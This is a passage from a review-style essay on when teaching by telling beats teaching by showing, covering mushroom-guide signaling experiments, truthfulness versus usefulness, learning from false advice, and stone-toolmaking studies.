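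After the researchers excluded people who failed comprehension or attention checks, 99 participants remained. They produced 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions, 2,772 utterances in total. People preferred instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at H = 2 and H = 4. Their choices changed a great deal between H = 1 and H = 2 (χ² = 336.1, p < .001) and much less between H = 2 and H = 4 (χ² = 40.3, p = .04). This is roughly what the model predicts, since one hidden patch is often enough to make a description the better choice.

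But people were less consistent than an ideal speaker. In an earlier simulation by Sumers and colleagues, a nearly ideal speaker gave no instructions once H was above 2. Preferences also varied a lot among participants, though only three used instructions exclusively and three used descriptions exclusively.

The training probably brought participants' choices closer to the model's predictions. One page, headed "Instruct or Teach?", explained that instructions name a specific mushroom, that a tourist who can't find it will choose at random, and that teaching gives general information. The researchers also told participants to consider the itinerary. So the experiment shows that people can apply the trade-off once someone explains it, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. Real tourists are also unlikely to choose at random when they can't find the mushroom they were told to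 pick, so an instruction may be more useful in real life than in the model.

### Working out how far ahead the guide is thinking

A pragmatic learner runs the model of the guide backwards with Bayes' rule:

L₁(w | s, u, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

This lets her infer something about the features of the mushroom he named if he gave an instruction, and about features he didn't mention if he gave a description. For example, if he says "green is worth 2", she concludes that no texture is likely to be worth 2 or −2.

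To use this equation she needs to know H, how far ahead the guide is thinking, which he rarely states. A wrong assumption in either direction can hurt her performance. If she assumes too long a horizon, she may mistake an instruction for a general rule. In an earlier simulation by Sumers and colleagues, the speaker had a horizon of 1 but the learner assumed a longer one, so the learner overgeneralised and did worse than a literal learner.

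Now suppose she assumes H = 1 and he says "green is worth 2" at the patch with no green mushrooms. In her model he cares only about this patch, where anything he says about green has the same effect, so he could equally have said "green is worth −2". She therefore learns nothing about green's value.

It is safer for her to treat the horizon as unknown and infer it from what he says. She starts with a belief P(H) about each possible horizon and adds up the results:

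L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ P(H) · S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

This works because guides with short horizons tend to give instructions and guides with long ones tend to give descriptions. For example, suppose the guide has only the two options from before, with β_S = 3, and the novice already knows the table and thinks H is equally likely to be 1 or 4. If she hears the instruction, her belief in H = 1 rises from 50% to 79%. If she hears "green is worth 2", it falls to 1%. In the full model she doesn't know the table, so she has to infer the table and H together, and her conclusions are less certain.

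### How much the learners gained

Sumers and colleagues fed the 2,772 human utterances to several artificial learners, so the results don't measure how well human tourists would have understood the utterances. They averaged each learner's score over all 84 patches. Picking at random would score 0 on average.

They also simulated 25 further picks in which the learner saw a noisy reward after each one and could learn from it. They measured her *regret*, the total points she missed by not taking the best mushroom each time. She chose by Thompson sampling, which means she drew one table at random, favouring those she found more plausible, and acted as if it were true. This made her experiment while she was unsure and do so less as she learned.

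| Learner | Average score over all patches | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The learner that inferred the horizon had a slightly higher average score than the one that was given it, and the difference was statistically significant. This can happen because participants didn't follow the model exactly. For example, somebody might have described green to a tourist with only one patch to visit. A learner given H = 1 can't account for that choice, whereas one that infers H will infer that the guide was considering a longer horizon.

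Both fixed assumptions reduced the learner's performance, but neither made it worse than the literal learner on average, unlike in the earlier simulation. The cautious assumption of H = 1 reduced performance more, probably because about two thirds of the utterances were for tourists with hidden patches ahead.

A single message cut regret by 16% to 22%. The exact reduction means little, because the researchers set the noise in the rewards arbitrarily, and noisier rewards would make advice more valuable. The learner that was given H did best on this measure. The literal learner did worst of those that received a message, partly because it followed instructions too closely. Of the instructions people gave, 57% named something less than ideal, such as a solid green mushroom. The literal learner kept taking the kind named whenever it appeared, even after its own experience suggested that spotted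 green was better.

Almost all of the benefit of pragmatic reasoning came from instructions. Compared with a literal reading, inferring the horizon and the table raised the average score by 0.42 after an instruction but lowered it by 0.07 after a description. A learner that used pragmatic reasoning for instructions and interpreted descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.98, higher than any learner in the table.

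### True descriptions and useful ones

The pragmatic learner does worse with descriptions because its model of the guide allows for exaggeration. At the patch above, the novice scores 0.99 if told the falsehood "spots are worth 2" and 0.77 if told the true statement. She doesn't always take the mushroom she thinks is best, and the bigger claim raises her chance of taking the spotted one from 91% to more than 99%. It also raises her average score at later patches slightly, from 0.56 to 0.64. A guide who cared only about her score would therefore exaggerate, and a learner who expects this and hears "spots are worth 1" will think it quite possible that they are worth 2.

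The participants almost always told the truth. The attention checks may have encouraged this, since they required people to report a feature's true value, and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than one of the eight wrong. But people often care about truth for its own sake, which the model leaves out.

In their 2021 simulations, Sumers and colleagues examined how exaggeration affects a listener's scores. A speaker who only wanted to say something true chose among the true descriptions at random, and the listener averaged 0.54 both at the visible patch and elsewhere. A speaker who wanted a high score at the visible patch made false statements 64% of the time. The listener then averaged 1.28 at that patch but 0.52 elsewhere, so a false statement chosen for one patch can mislead her at another.

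The simulated speaker became more truthful when he had to consider all nine mushrooms at once, and an ideal speaker always said "green is worth 2". This was partly because the highest value he could state was 2, so he could not exaggerate the worth of green. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the practical value of honesty over long horizons.

A follow-up by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, measured how people weigh truth against usefulness. Their model gives an utterance the value

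U_C = λ · U_R + (1 − λ) · U_T

where U_R is the number of points the listener can expect at the patch, and U_T is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's score.

In the first experiment, participants again played mushroom guides. They chose from the full set of 30 descriptions to help a tourist who had three mushrooms in front of him. Some were steered towards truth, some towards usefulness, and the rest towards neither. People considered both truth and usefulness. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a code library that includes this model, lists the best-fitting λ as 0.35 for the truth group, 0.55 for the neutral group and 0.85 for the usefulness group.

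With these weights, a false statement loses 2(1 − λ) compared with a true one, and each extra point for the tourist adds λ. At λ = 0.55, the guide therefore prefers a falsehood only if it earns the tourist about 1.6 points more than the best true alternative. Exaggerating the value of spots gains only about 0.2 points at the guide's patch. If participants in the foraging experiment had similar priorities, this would explain why they told the truth, since a true description was usually nearly as useful.

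The second experiment removed that option by showing participants one statement at a time. They used a slider to show whether they would say it or stay silent. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) reused the design and gives two examples. The false statement "Red is worth 1" can steer a tourist away from a bad blue mushroom, while the true statement "Spots are worth 1" can lead him to a spotted blue mushroom worth −1.

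People traded truth off against usefulness, and were more willing to endorse a falsehood the more it would help. The fitted weight on usefulness, λ, was 0.75 for people given no encouragement either way, 0.15 for those explicitly encouraged to be truthful, and 0.90 for those encouraged to be useful. Neither of the last two groups completely ignored the other consideration.

Everyday speech is similar. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that people asked for the time often round it to the nearest five minutes, but give the exact time to someone setting a watch. This suggests that a learner can usually take a description as true, and should be suspicious mainly when no true statement would have helped her at the patch in view.

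### From instructions to demonstrations

The foraging experiment had no demonstration condition, so applying its results to showing is an inference. A demonstration is as closely tied to one patch as the instruction "pick the spotted red one" is, so a novice who merely copies the guide's pick gains as much at an identical patch, and as little elsewhere, as she would from the instruction. Demonstration should be most useful when she is about to face the same situation, and less useful the longer she will be on her own. She should also gain a lot by asking why the guide made that choice, as the pragmatic learners did with instructions.

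At long horizons, demonstration may be even weaker than instruction. The guide can give her an instruction worth 0.75 per pick in the long run, to pick spotted green mushrooms, even when there are none nearby. But he can only demonstrate with the mushrooms at this patch, and the best of those is the spotted red one, worth 0.25.

By this reasoning, the object-collecting game was a hard test for demonstration. The learner never played the same map again after her teacher replayed it, so in the model's terms only future reward counted. This may partly explain why chat teachers who could see the features almost never mentioned particular objects, and why demonstration did badly on the harder rules. A version in which the learner replays the same map after each lesson would show whether demonstration catches up with chat when the horizon is short.

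The clue about the horizon probably doesn't carry over to that game. A novice can learn from her guide's choice to give an instruction only because he could have given a description instead. When researchers assign a teacher to the demonstration condition, his use of demonstration is not evidence of how far ahead he is thinking. The learner has to look for signs in the demonstration itself, such as the detours and backtracking that Ho and colleagues found when people were showing a route instead of just following it.

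## Do people apply a rule they were told differently from one they worked out?

A mushroom guide's teaching matters most when the novice is on her own and finds kinds he never mentioned. If he told her a rule, she only has to apply it, but if he gave her examples, she has to work out a rule herself, and it may not be the one he had in mind. He may also have been wrong, in which case it matters how soon she notices.

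### Definitions and labelled pictures

Moskvichev (2022), in *Language-Based Learning*, reports three experiments, run with Roman Tikhonov and Mark Steyvers, that compared definitions with examples. Teachers and students saw drawings of fish that varied in up to four features (mouth, top fin, tail and belly colour). A teacher studied 30 fish labelled type A or type B and tried to work out the rule, such as "long-tailed fish are type B". Teachers who could then sort new fish with at least 85% accuracy prepared three lessons for different students. One lesson was in words, one used labelled fish that the teacher drew with sliders, and one mixed the two. Each student studied one lesson, with no time limit, and then sorted 30 fish.

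Words and examples worked about equally well when teachers could produce as much as they liked. In the first experiment, with 171 students, the median student sorted 90% of the fish correctly after a lesson in words and 97% after examples or a mixture of the two. In the second, with 316 students and fish that were harder to tell apart, the odds of a correct answer were about 40% lower with words alone or examples alone than with the mixture. The mixed lessons contained more material, but Moskvichev found no sign that longer lessons led to better sorting.

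One definition was as effective as four or five examples. *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words* (Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers, 2019), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same first experiment, got the number in its title by dividing the average definition length, 34.86 words, by the average number of examples, 4.86. The thesis used medians and got eight words per example. Neither figure applies generally. Most of a definition's usefulness probably comes from the word that names the right feature, and a fifth long-tailed fish adds little to the first four.

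In the third experiment, teachers could use only ten words or two examples. This limit restricted the writers more, because the median lesson in the easiest condition of the earlier experiments had 21.5 words but only two examples. Students now either understood the rule or sorted at chance. When the number of varying features rose from two to four, a student's chance of understanding the rule seemed to fall after a lesson with examples (95% interval from −61 to +1 percentage points), while the effect after a lesson in words was less clear (−40 to +21).

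Moskvichev concludes that words are more robust when a teacher can't say much. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of the published study, *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), also describes talking as more reliable in that case. But the two intervals overlap so much that the evidence that telling and showing differ is fairly weak.

There is good reason to expect a difference, though. If two example fish differ in all four features, four one-feature rules fit them equally well, and the learner can't tell which rule is right. A teacher who writes "type B has a long tail" avoids this problem without having to plan his examples.

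Labelled pictures differ from demonstrations because each one gives the right answer for that fish, whereas a demonstrator who leaves a mushroom alone only hints that it is bad. The results are therefore evidence about learning from cases in general, and only indirectly about learning by watching someone.

### Near misses and reversed rules

Telling a rule doesn't guarantee that the learner ends up with the same rule. In their 2019 paper, Moskvichev and colleagues model the teacher's words as a noisy signal. The teacher tries to convey the true rule h, and the student comes away with some rule h′ with probability

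P(h′ | h) ∝ exp(η · σ)

Here σ is the correlation between the two rules' answers across all cases, and η is the effort the teacher puts into explaining. At η = 0 the student learns nothing, and as η grows, her chance of receiving the true rule rises to 1.

Suppose fish tails come in eight equally common lengths and the four longest belong to type B. A student who puts the boundary one step too low gets one fish in eight wrong (her rule's correlation with the true one is 0.77). A student who thinks the fin matters gets half wrong (correlation 0), and one who swaps the labels gets them all wrong (correlation −1). At η = 3, a student is about twice as likely to receive the true rule as the one with the misplaced boundary, 20 times as likely as the fin rule and 400 times as likely as the reversed rule.

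Reversed rules seem to have been more common than that. In the second fish experiment, Moskvichev excluded 24 of the 345 students he had recruited because they scored below 32%, and he suggests that most had learned the opposite of the true rule. Only about one in 50 people would score that low by guessing, but students who consistently applied a reversed rule to new fish would do worse than guessers. "Type A" and "type B" are easy to mix up, so this mistake is probably rarer with "good" and "bad". Moskvichev doesn't report whether the 24 had learned from words or from examples.

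The 2019 paper also argues that examples are better than words for teaching fine differences. Teachers wrote longer definitions when the two types looked alike, but they didn't draw more examples. The third experiment in the thesis doesn't support this. Among students who had understood the rule, fine differences lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points after words and by 10 to 19 after examples.

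### Following bad advice

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) tested what happens when a learner understands the teacher but the teacher is wrong. They had people choose repeatedly between options that paid off with different probabilities, and falsely told them that one option had the highest, or the lowest, chance of reward. Participants' choices followed the advice even though the outcomes contradicted it.

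Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and analyzed data from 103 people. Participants saw six unfamiliar symbols in three fixed pairs, AB, CD and EF, and had to learn which symbol in each pair was more often correct. Pairs CD and EF had the same odds, and C and E were the better choices. Before starting, participants saw symbol D with the message "This symbol has the best chance of being correct." This message is a description in the terms used for the mushroom guide, though psychologists call it an instruction.

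Each pair came up 80 times, with feedback after every choice. The regression implies that, averaged over those rounds, a typical participant chose the better symbol about 66% of the time in the pair without advice, but only 43% of the time in the pair with D. Participants moved away from the advice slowly as the rounds went on.

Participants then took a test without feedback, in which any two symbols could appear together. Although D and F had led to positive feedback equally often, the odds that a participant would choose D over F were nearly five to one. This mistaken preference for D also affected choices in pairs they had never seen. They chose the better symbol about 79% of the time when it was newly paired with F, but about 53% of the time, close to chance, when it was newly paired with D.

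Participants earned $20 however well they did, so they had little reason to work hard at correcting the mistake. People with money or health at stake might give up bad advice sooner.

### Three ways for a false belief to last

The simplest explanation is that advice changes where the learner starts. In the standard model, she keeps an estimate Q of how often an option pays off and updates it after each choice:

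Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The outcome r is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and α is her learning rate. *Developmental Changes in Learning*, a review, uses ice cream to illustrate a biased start. Someone who has heard that a flavour is good might begin with an estimate of 0.8 for it and 0 for the others.

Another possibility is that advice changes how she learns from later outcomes. After choosing the recommended option, she exaggerates rewards and discounts disappointments by some factor b:

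Q ← Q + α·b·(r − Q) after a reward

Q ← Q + (α/b)·(r − Q) after no reward

Tardiff and colleagues added a model in which she learns the true value but adds a fixed bonus ρ to the recommended option whenever she chooses. She then picks D over C with probability

P(D) = exp(β(Q_D + ρ)) / [exp(β(Q_D + ρ)) + exp(β·Q_C)]

where β is again a measure of how reliably she chooses.

The three explanations make different predictions for a long series of outcomes. Suppose the recommended symbol pays off 30% of the time and the other symbol 70%, and α is 0.1. The table gives the average value the learner acts on when she considers the recommended symbol.

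| Effect of the advice | At the start | After choosing it 10 times | After 40 times | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased start (Q = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Biased learning (b = 2, Q starts at 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Bonus when choosing (ρ = 0.5, Q starts at 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The effect of a biased starting estimate fades as she sees more outcomes, but biased learning has a lasting effect because her estimate settles at 0.3b² / (0.3b² + 0.7). If b is 3, that is 0.79, and she will always judge the bad symbol better than the good one.

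The gradual improvement over the rounds fits a starting belief that fades, so a biased start may be part of the explanation. But it doesn't easily explain why people still strongly preferred D after so much feedback, unless they learned very slowly. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* makes a similar argument about misleading cues, which should lose their influence unless people also learn less from outcomes that contradict them. Tardiff and colleagues didn't fit a model with a biased start, so the case against it rests on this reasoning.

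The evidence conflicts on the other two explanations, biased learning and the bonus. Doll and colleagues got the best fit with biased learning, and *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* cites earlier computational and neural results that also support it. Tardiff and colleagues got the best fit with the bonus. Their bonus model had an AIC (a measure of fit where lower is better) of 27,392 in the training rounds, compared with 27,626 for biased learning and 27,706 for no bias. It also did best on the final test (9,433, compared with 9,756 and 10,129). But in the training rounds, Tardiff and colleagues couldn't clearly rule out a variant in which the bias shrinks as the learner becomes surer of the symbol's value.

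How to undo a bad lesson depends on how the advice affected the learner. If she has an accurate estimate of an option's value but follows the advice instead, telling her to forget the advice might correct her choices at once. If the advice has distorted her estimate, she would have to learn the value again. Researchers could distinguish these cases by withdrawing the advice just before the final test.

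People can also hold on to false beliefs that nobody taught them. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which two options were equally good, but participants saw one of them more often at first and came to think that the options differed. When rewards were rare, participants kept trying both and corrected the mistake, but when rewards came 75% of the time, they settled on a favourite early and never discovered that the options were equal. So the persistence of false beliefs in the advice experiments isn't unique to beliefs people were told, though telling can create a false belief before the learner has seen any outcomes.

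### Reading the odds and living with them

Even when information is true, its form can change what people do with it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) report in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that people can make dramatically different choices depending on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience. The difference mainly concerns rare events. As Barron and Ursino (2013) summarise it in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, people give rare events too much weight when they read about them, but behave as if they give them too little when they learn from experience.

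Part of the gap comes from small samples. Suppose one red mushroom in 20 makes people ill. A novice who is told this may well avoid all red mushrooms. A novice who has eaten ten without being told has a 60% chance of never having fallen ill, in which case she would have no reason to be careful. Fox and Hadar proposed that such small samples explain the gap, whereas Barron and Ursino argue that it goes beyond sampling error. Memory may contribute too. According to Moskvichev, a 2018 review by Wulff and colleagues found that in many cases the gap may come from people giving more weight to recent outcomes, which usually don't include a rare event.

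When people are given a description of the odds and also see the outcomes, they sometimes ignore the description. *Instructional control in choice tasks* (Viúdez, Keating and colleagues, 2022) cites two experiments in which people who had both chose almost exactly like people who only saw the outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of participants who kept following a false tip through 80 rounds.

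Viúdez and colleagues suggest that whether people use a description depends on how much the options differ in value. In the experiments where people ignored the description, both options were worth about the same, so it couldn't help them much. In their own experiment, 47 students chose 100 times between an option that paid a point 40% of the time and one that paid a point 20% of the time, and another 100 times between options that paid 40% and 80% of the time. Students who could read the percentages chose the better option more often in both tasks. The differences were moderate (d = 0.57 and 0.52), but the researchers used one-tailed tests, and with the usual two-tailed tests the p-values would be about .06 and .08.

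The wording probably matters too. Readers given a label such as "40%" still have to compare the options themselves, which they don't need to do if they are told "this symbol has the best chance."

Watching a demonstration differs from experiencing outcomes. A guide who knows that one red mushroom in 20 is poisonous will walk past all of them. A novice who follows him sees him avoid every red mushroom, whereas tasting them herself would have given her a run of pleasant meals. Demonstration may therefore warn of a rare danger better than experience does, although she can't learn from it whether the danger is rare or certain. This is an inference, because the gap studies compared reading about outcomes with experiencing them and had no demonstrator.

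### How far a lesson reaches

"Blue ones are bad" applies to every blue mushroom, including kinds the guide has never seen. A novice who follows this rule judges all of them correctly from the first day if the guide is right. But if he is wrong, she repeats his mistake, as the students did with their teachers' mistakes about invented species. She also gathers no evidence against the advice because she avoids blue mushrooms, just as the player avoided harmless green blocks.

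After a demonstration, a learner has to decide which cases the lesson covers, and learners in the object-collecting game tended to settle on rules that were too simple or too broad. Two novices who watched the same guide may therefore misjudge different mushrooms, while two who heard the same false statement will misjudge the same ones.

A learner might recover more easily from a misleading demonstration than from a misleading statement, because she knows that she was guessing at the general rule. But she might also be more attached to a conclusion she reached herself. The experiments on false advice can't settle this, because they compared bad advice with no advice. A direct test would have one group read that a poor symbol is the best, have another group watch someone choose it repeatedly, and then give both groups the same outcomes.

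The puzzle-box study comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, children passed on useless actions more faithfully after instructions than after a demonstration. But the study tested whether they repeated a sequence of actions, and gave them no series of rewards and losses from which they could learn which option was better.

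## Why does showing win for manual skills?

The tasks so far required little manual skill. Anyone who knew which objects were good could steer an avatar to them. Making something is harder, because a person can know what result she wants and still be unable to produce it. The best-studied case is stone toolmaking, or *knapping*, which means striking a stone (the core) with a hammerstone to break off sharp flakes. Most knapping experiments were designed to test theories about the origin of language, but their results also show when telling stops being more effective than showing.

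### Speech on its own

Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, ran the first knapping experiment with a group that learned from speech alone. One skilled tutor taught 61 students individually for five minutes each, using only gestures with 27, only speech with 23 and both with 11. Another 10 students had no instruction. A separate protocol gives the details of the teaching. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to make as many usable flakes as possible. The researchers wanted the speech-only and gesture-only groups to be about twice as large as the other two, and no-shows made the sizes more uneven.

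| Average per student | No instruction | Speech | Gesture | Speech and gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable flakes | 4.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Share of flakes that were usable | 15% | 19% | 27% | 30% |
| Cutting edge (mm) | 18.8 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 28.7 |
| Quality score | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The speech group did significantly worse than the gesture group on all four measures and no better than the students without instruction. Even so, on two of three questions, the speech group was more satisfied with their instruction than the students without instruction were.

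Adding speech to gesture brought no significant gain, and Cataldo and colleagues conclude that gesture produced all of the benefit. But students taught with both had the highest average on three of the four measures. In quality, they led the gesture group by about 0.7 standard deviations, and an experiment with groups of 27 and 11 can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation. The study is therefore weak evidence that speech adds nothing to gesture, though it is good evidence that speech alone teaches knapping badly.

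The untaught students did fairly well because people can discover the basics alone, so a lesson has to improve on what students would work out themselves. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022), all 25 participants who knew no knapping technique came up with one unaided.

Speech alone also did badly in a simulated medical emergency. *A randomized controlled simulation trial comparing video-assisted with telephone-assisted and unassisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2023) tested students without medical training. Only 57% of those guided by telephone put their hands in the right place for chest compressions, compared with 71% of those without help and 96% of those guided over a video link. The video link may have let the instructor see the student's hands as well as demonstrate, so the trial is better evidence against speech alone than for demonstration.

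The most direct comparison of pure telling with pure showing concerns memory. *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents* (2026) cites several studies in which children and adults recalled a series of actions substantially better after a silent video than after spoken instructions. Putting a list of actions into words doesn't shorten it the way a phrase like "filled pink" sums up many cases.

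### Watching on its own

Watching somebody skilled isn't enough either. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015), 184 people learned to knap stone in chains. Each person had five minutes to learn from the previous one, made as many good flakes as possible from one core, and then acted as tutor to the next. There were five conditions with six chains each, and a trained knapper started every chain. Each condition allowed the tutor to do everything the previous condition allowed, plus something more. The figures are estimates for the first learner in a chain.

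| Condition | What it added | Total quality | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance of a usable flake per blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Pupil sees only the tutor's flakes | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| Imitation or emulation | Pupil watches the tutor make flakes | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | Tutor can slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the pupil's grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
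| Gestural teaching | Both can use any gesture, but no sounds | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
| Verbal teaching | Both can speak | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

Pupils who watched a tutor at work did little better than those who saw only the tutor's flakes. The share of usable flakes jumped when tutors could also slow down, turn to give the pupil a clearer view, and correct the pupil's grip. In Ho and colleagues' terms, the watched tutors were doing the task, whereas the teaching tutors were showing it. The payments encouraged this difference, because Morgan and colleagues paid the watched tutors partly for their own performance while demonstrating and the teaching tutors partly for how well their pupils later did.

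*Teaching to make stone tools* (Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera, 2017) also found that watching was an inefficient way to learn. Three groups of ten novices knapped identical bricks. Those who could only watch and copy an expert struck 3,041 blows, compared with 1,744 for those he taught with gestures and 1,369 for those he also spoke to. Each group produced about 350 flakes.

Learners probably lose more by only watching when the task is difficult. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (2023) cites an experiment by Caldwell and colleagues in which people could learn a simple knot by watching someone tie it, or by seeing only the finished knot, but needed active teaching to learn a complex one.

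### Speech added to showing

The verbal teaching that Morgan and colleagues tested included everything in gestural teaching, so they didn't test speech alone. Verbal teaching raised total quality by about 19% and the number of usable flakes by 16% compared with gestural teaching, and it raised quality by 82% compared with seeing only the tutor's flakes. The estimates for gestural and verbal teaching overlap a good deal, and Cataldo and colleagues note that verbal teaching wasn't significantly better on any single measure. Morgan and colleagues base their claim on all six measures together.

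The two studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. Only Cataldo and colleagues tested speech without showing, and it failed. In both studies, average quality rose when speech was added to gesture, though neither study was large enough to measure the gain precisely. The two quality scores aren't comparable, because Morgan and colleagues added up the quality of each person's flakes, whereas Cataldo and colleagues averaged it.

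Measuring only the flakes can also miss the benefits of speech. Lombao and colleagues asked novices to copy a method in which the knapper turns the core over after each flake and strikes the scar it left. This let the researchers separate understanding the method from the physical skill of carrying it out. Their verbal group both watched and heard the expert, and could ask questions.

| Share of flakes that followed the method | Beside the expert | Alone, 30 minutes later |
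|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 6% | 2% |
| Gestures | 59% | 5% |
| Watching and speech | 80% | 53% |

The gesture and speech groups didn't differ clearly in physical skill. The speech group removed more stone per blow, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .07). Speech did help novices remember the method much better. The method fits into one sentence: turn the stone over each time and strike the fresh scar. Novices who learned it through gestures could follow along beside the expert but had mostly forgotten it half an hour later.

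Speech can also give a learner a plan beyond her ability. In *The Role of Verbal Interaction During Experimental Bifacial Stone Tool Manufacture* (2014), Putt, Woods and Franciscus taught 24 novices to make handaxes, larger tools shaped on both sides, in five weekly sessions. One group saw demonstrations with spoken advice, and the other had silent demonstrations, pointing and help handling the stones. An expert who didn't know there were two groups rated their handaxes about equally, but the speech group had more failed blows and made thicker flakes. Putt and colleagues think these novices were copying the instructor's ambitious way of preparing the stone before they had the skill for it. The groups were small and nobody tested their dexterity beforehand, so they may also have differed in natural ability.

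Recent work on sport has also added speech to showing rather than testing speech alone. In *Effect of guided dual-sensory information on motor learning outcomes based on spatiotemporal dimensions*, Sha and Chiu (2025) taught 132 pupils a basketball shot with a silent video, a narrated one, or a narrated one with flashing markers on the parts of the body to watch. All three groups improved their shooting. Narration improved the pupils' technique, and those who also had markers shot better afterwards than those with the silent video. However, each group was a single school class, so differences between the classes may have affected the results.

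### Why a blow is hard to describe

A good blow needs the right force, angle and point of impact, and people have only rough words for most of these. Suppose, for illustration, that each must fall within a particular tenth of its possible range, so a random blow succeeds one time in 1,000. If the teacher can only say "low", "medium" or "high" for each, a student who follows the instructions still has to guess within a third of each range, and succeeds 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If a demonstration narrows each range to a fifth, the student succeeds 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time.

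The teacher could state the angle in degrees, but the learner would have to judge degrees by eye while swinging a stone. In the object-collecting game, one familiar word was enough to describe each feature, but learners couldn't tell why an object was worth collecting just by watching someone collect it.

A demonstration shows the force, angle and point of impact together, without naming them. But Morgan and colleagues suggest that the speed of a blow hides its angle and point of impact from someone who only watches. Their tutors could slow the blow down or point to the right spot. Expert pianists also adjust their demonstrations. In *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching* (2022), they played short notes even shorter when teaching articulation, and exaggerated the contrast between loud and soft when teaching dynamics.

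Pointing helps even when a task has well-established terms. In keyhole surgery, the trainee works from a picture on a screen, and with spoken instructions alone must first work out which part of the picture the instructor means. In *Telestration with augmented reality improves surgical performance through gaze guidance*, Felinska, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) had 40 medical students do a series of exercises, sometimes with spoken instructions alone and sometimes with the instructor's hand gestures also projected onto the screen. On seven basic exercises, the gestures reduced the average number of errors from 1.94 to 0.18, and the time students took to look at the right place from about two seconds to a fifth of a second.

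Technical words become more useful once the learner knows what they refer to. Morgan and colleagues suggest that labels like "platform angle" (the platform is the surface the knapper strikes) helped their verbal group by breaking the task into parts. Lombao and colleagues think such terms made the method easier to understand and remember. A tutor who can speak and point can teach a term by pointing to what it refers to, and then use it. In the speech-only condition, the tutor had to explain any such term with other words.

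Some of this knowledge was lost as it was passed on. In the verbal chains, teaching about the platform edge stayed accurate for longer than teaching about the angle. This fits the idea that an edge is easier to identify than an angle, but accurate teaching about the ridges on the core, which are also easy to point to, disappeared quickly. By the fifth person, performance was similar in all five conditions. Morgan and colleagues attribute the loss to the lessons lasting only five minutes, and think that practice between lessons would have preserved more.

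Musicians often use metaphor for ideas that are hard to put into words. *Theoretical Framework for Facilitating Young Musicians' Learning of Expressive Performance* (2021) notes that this can help, but that the imagery can be vague or obscure. *Independent practice approaches for expressive piano performance* (2026) compared listening to a model performance, studying the structure of the music and imagining a story for it. None was best overall. Listening to a model seemed most useful for refining details of the sound, while studying the structure helped with organising the performance as a whole.

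### Skill and value in the same task

In the stone-tool experiments, participants could learn what made a flake good before anyone taught them to knap. Both Morgan and colleagues and Cataldo and colleagues first gave them five minutes with flakes of varying quality, leather and wooden sticks. Showing did better in these experiments, where participants knew what they wanted to make but not how to make it. Telling did better in the object-collecting game, where steering was easy but the objects' values were hidden. These results don't conflict, because learners lacked skill in the first task and knowledge of what was valuable in the second.

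Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025), in *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, draw a related distinction between knowing how to knap and knowing what to knap or where to find it. The mushroom guide's novice needs both kinds of knowledge too. She may know which mushrooms are edible but crush them as she picks them, or she may cut them cleanly but take home a poisonous one. The guide can correct the second mistake with a sentence, but he would correct the first better by showing her how to cut a mushroom with his knife.

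Some tasks done with the hands require no new manual skill. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) had people make baskets from everyday materials to carry as much rice as possible. In the teaching chains, earlier builders could talk to the next one but couldn't touch the materials, and nobody could watch anyone else build before taking a turn. One of these 50 baskets broke, compared with 10 of 50 when people had watched the previous builder and 14 of 50 when they had inspected finished baskets. The amount of rice carried didn't clearly differ. Adults can already cut and fasten, so a builder mainly needed to know which designs would hold, and earlier builders could tell her. The earlier builders had also tested their own baskets, whereas people who only watched never learned how well the baskets worked, which may explain part of the difference in breakage.

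Teaching outside the laboratory seems to follow a similar division. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* (2019) reports that children learned by watching and imitating when they could see how something was done, while people used teaching to pass on abstract information.

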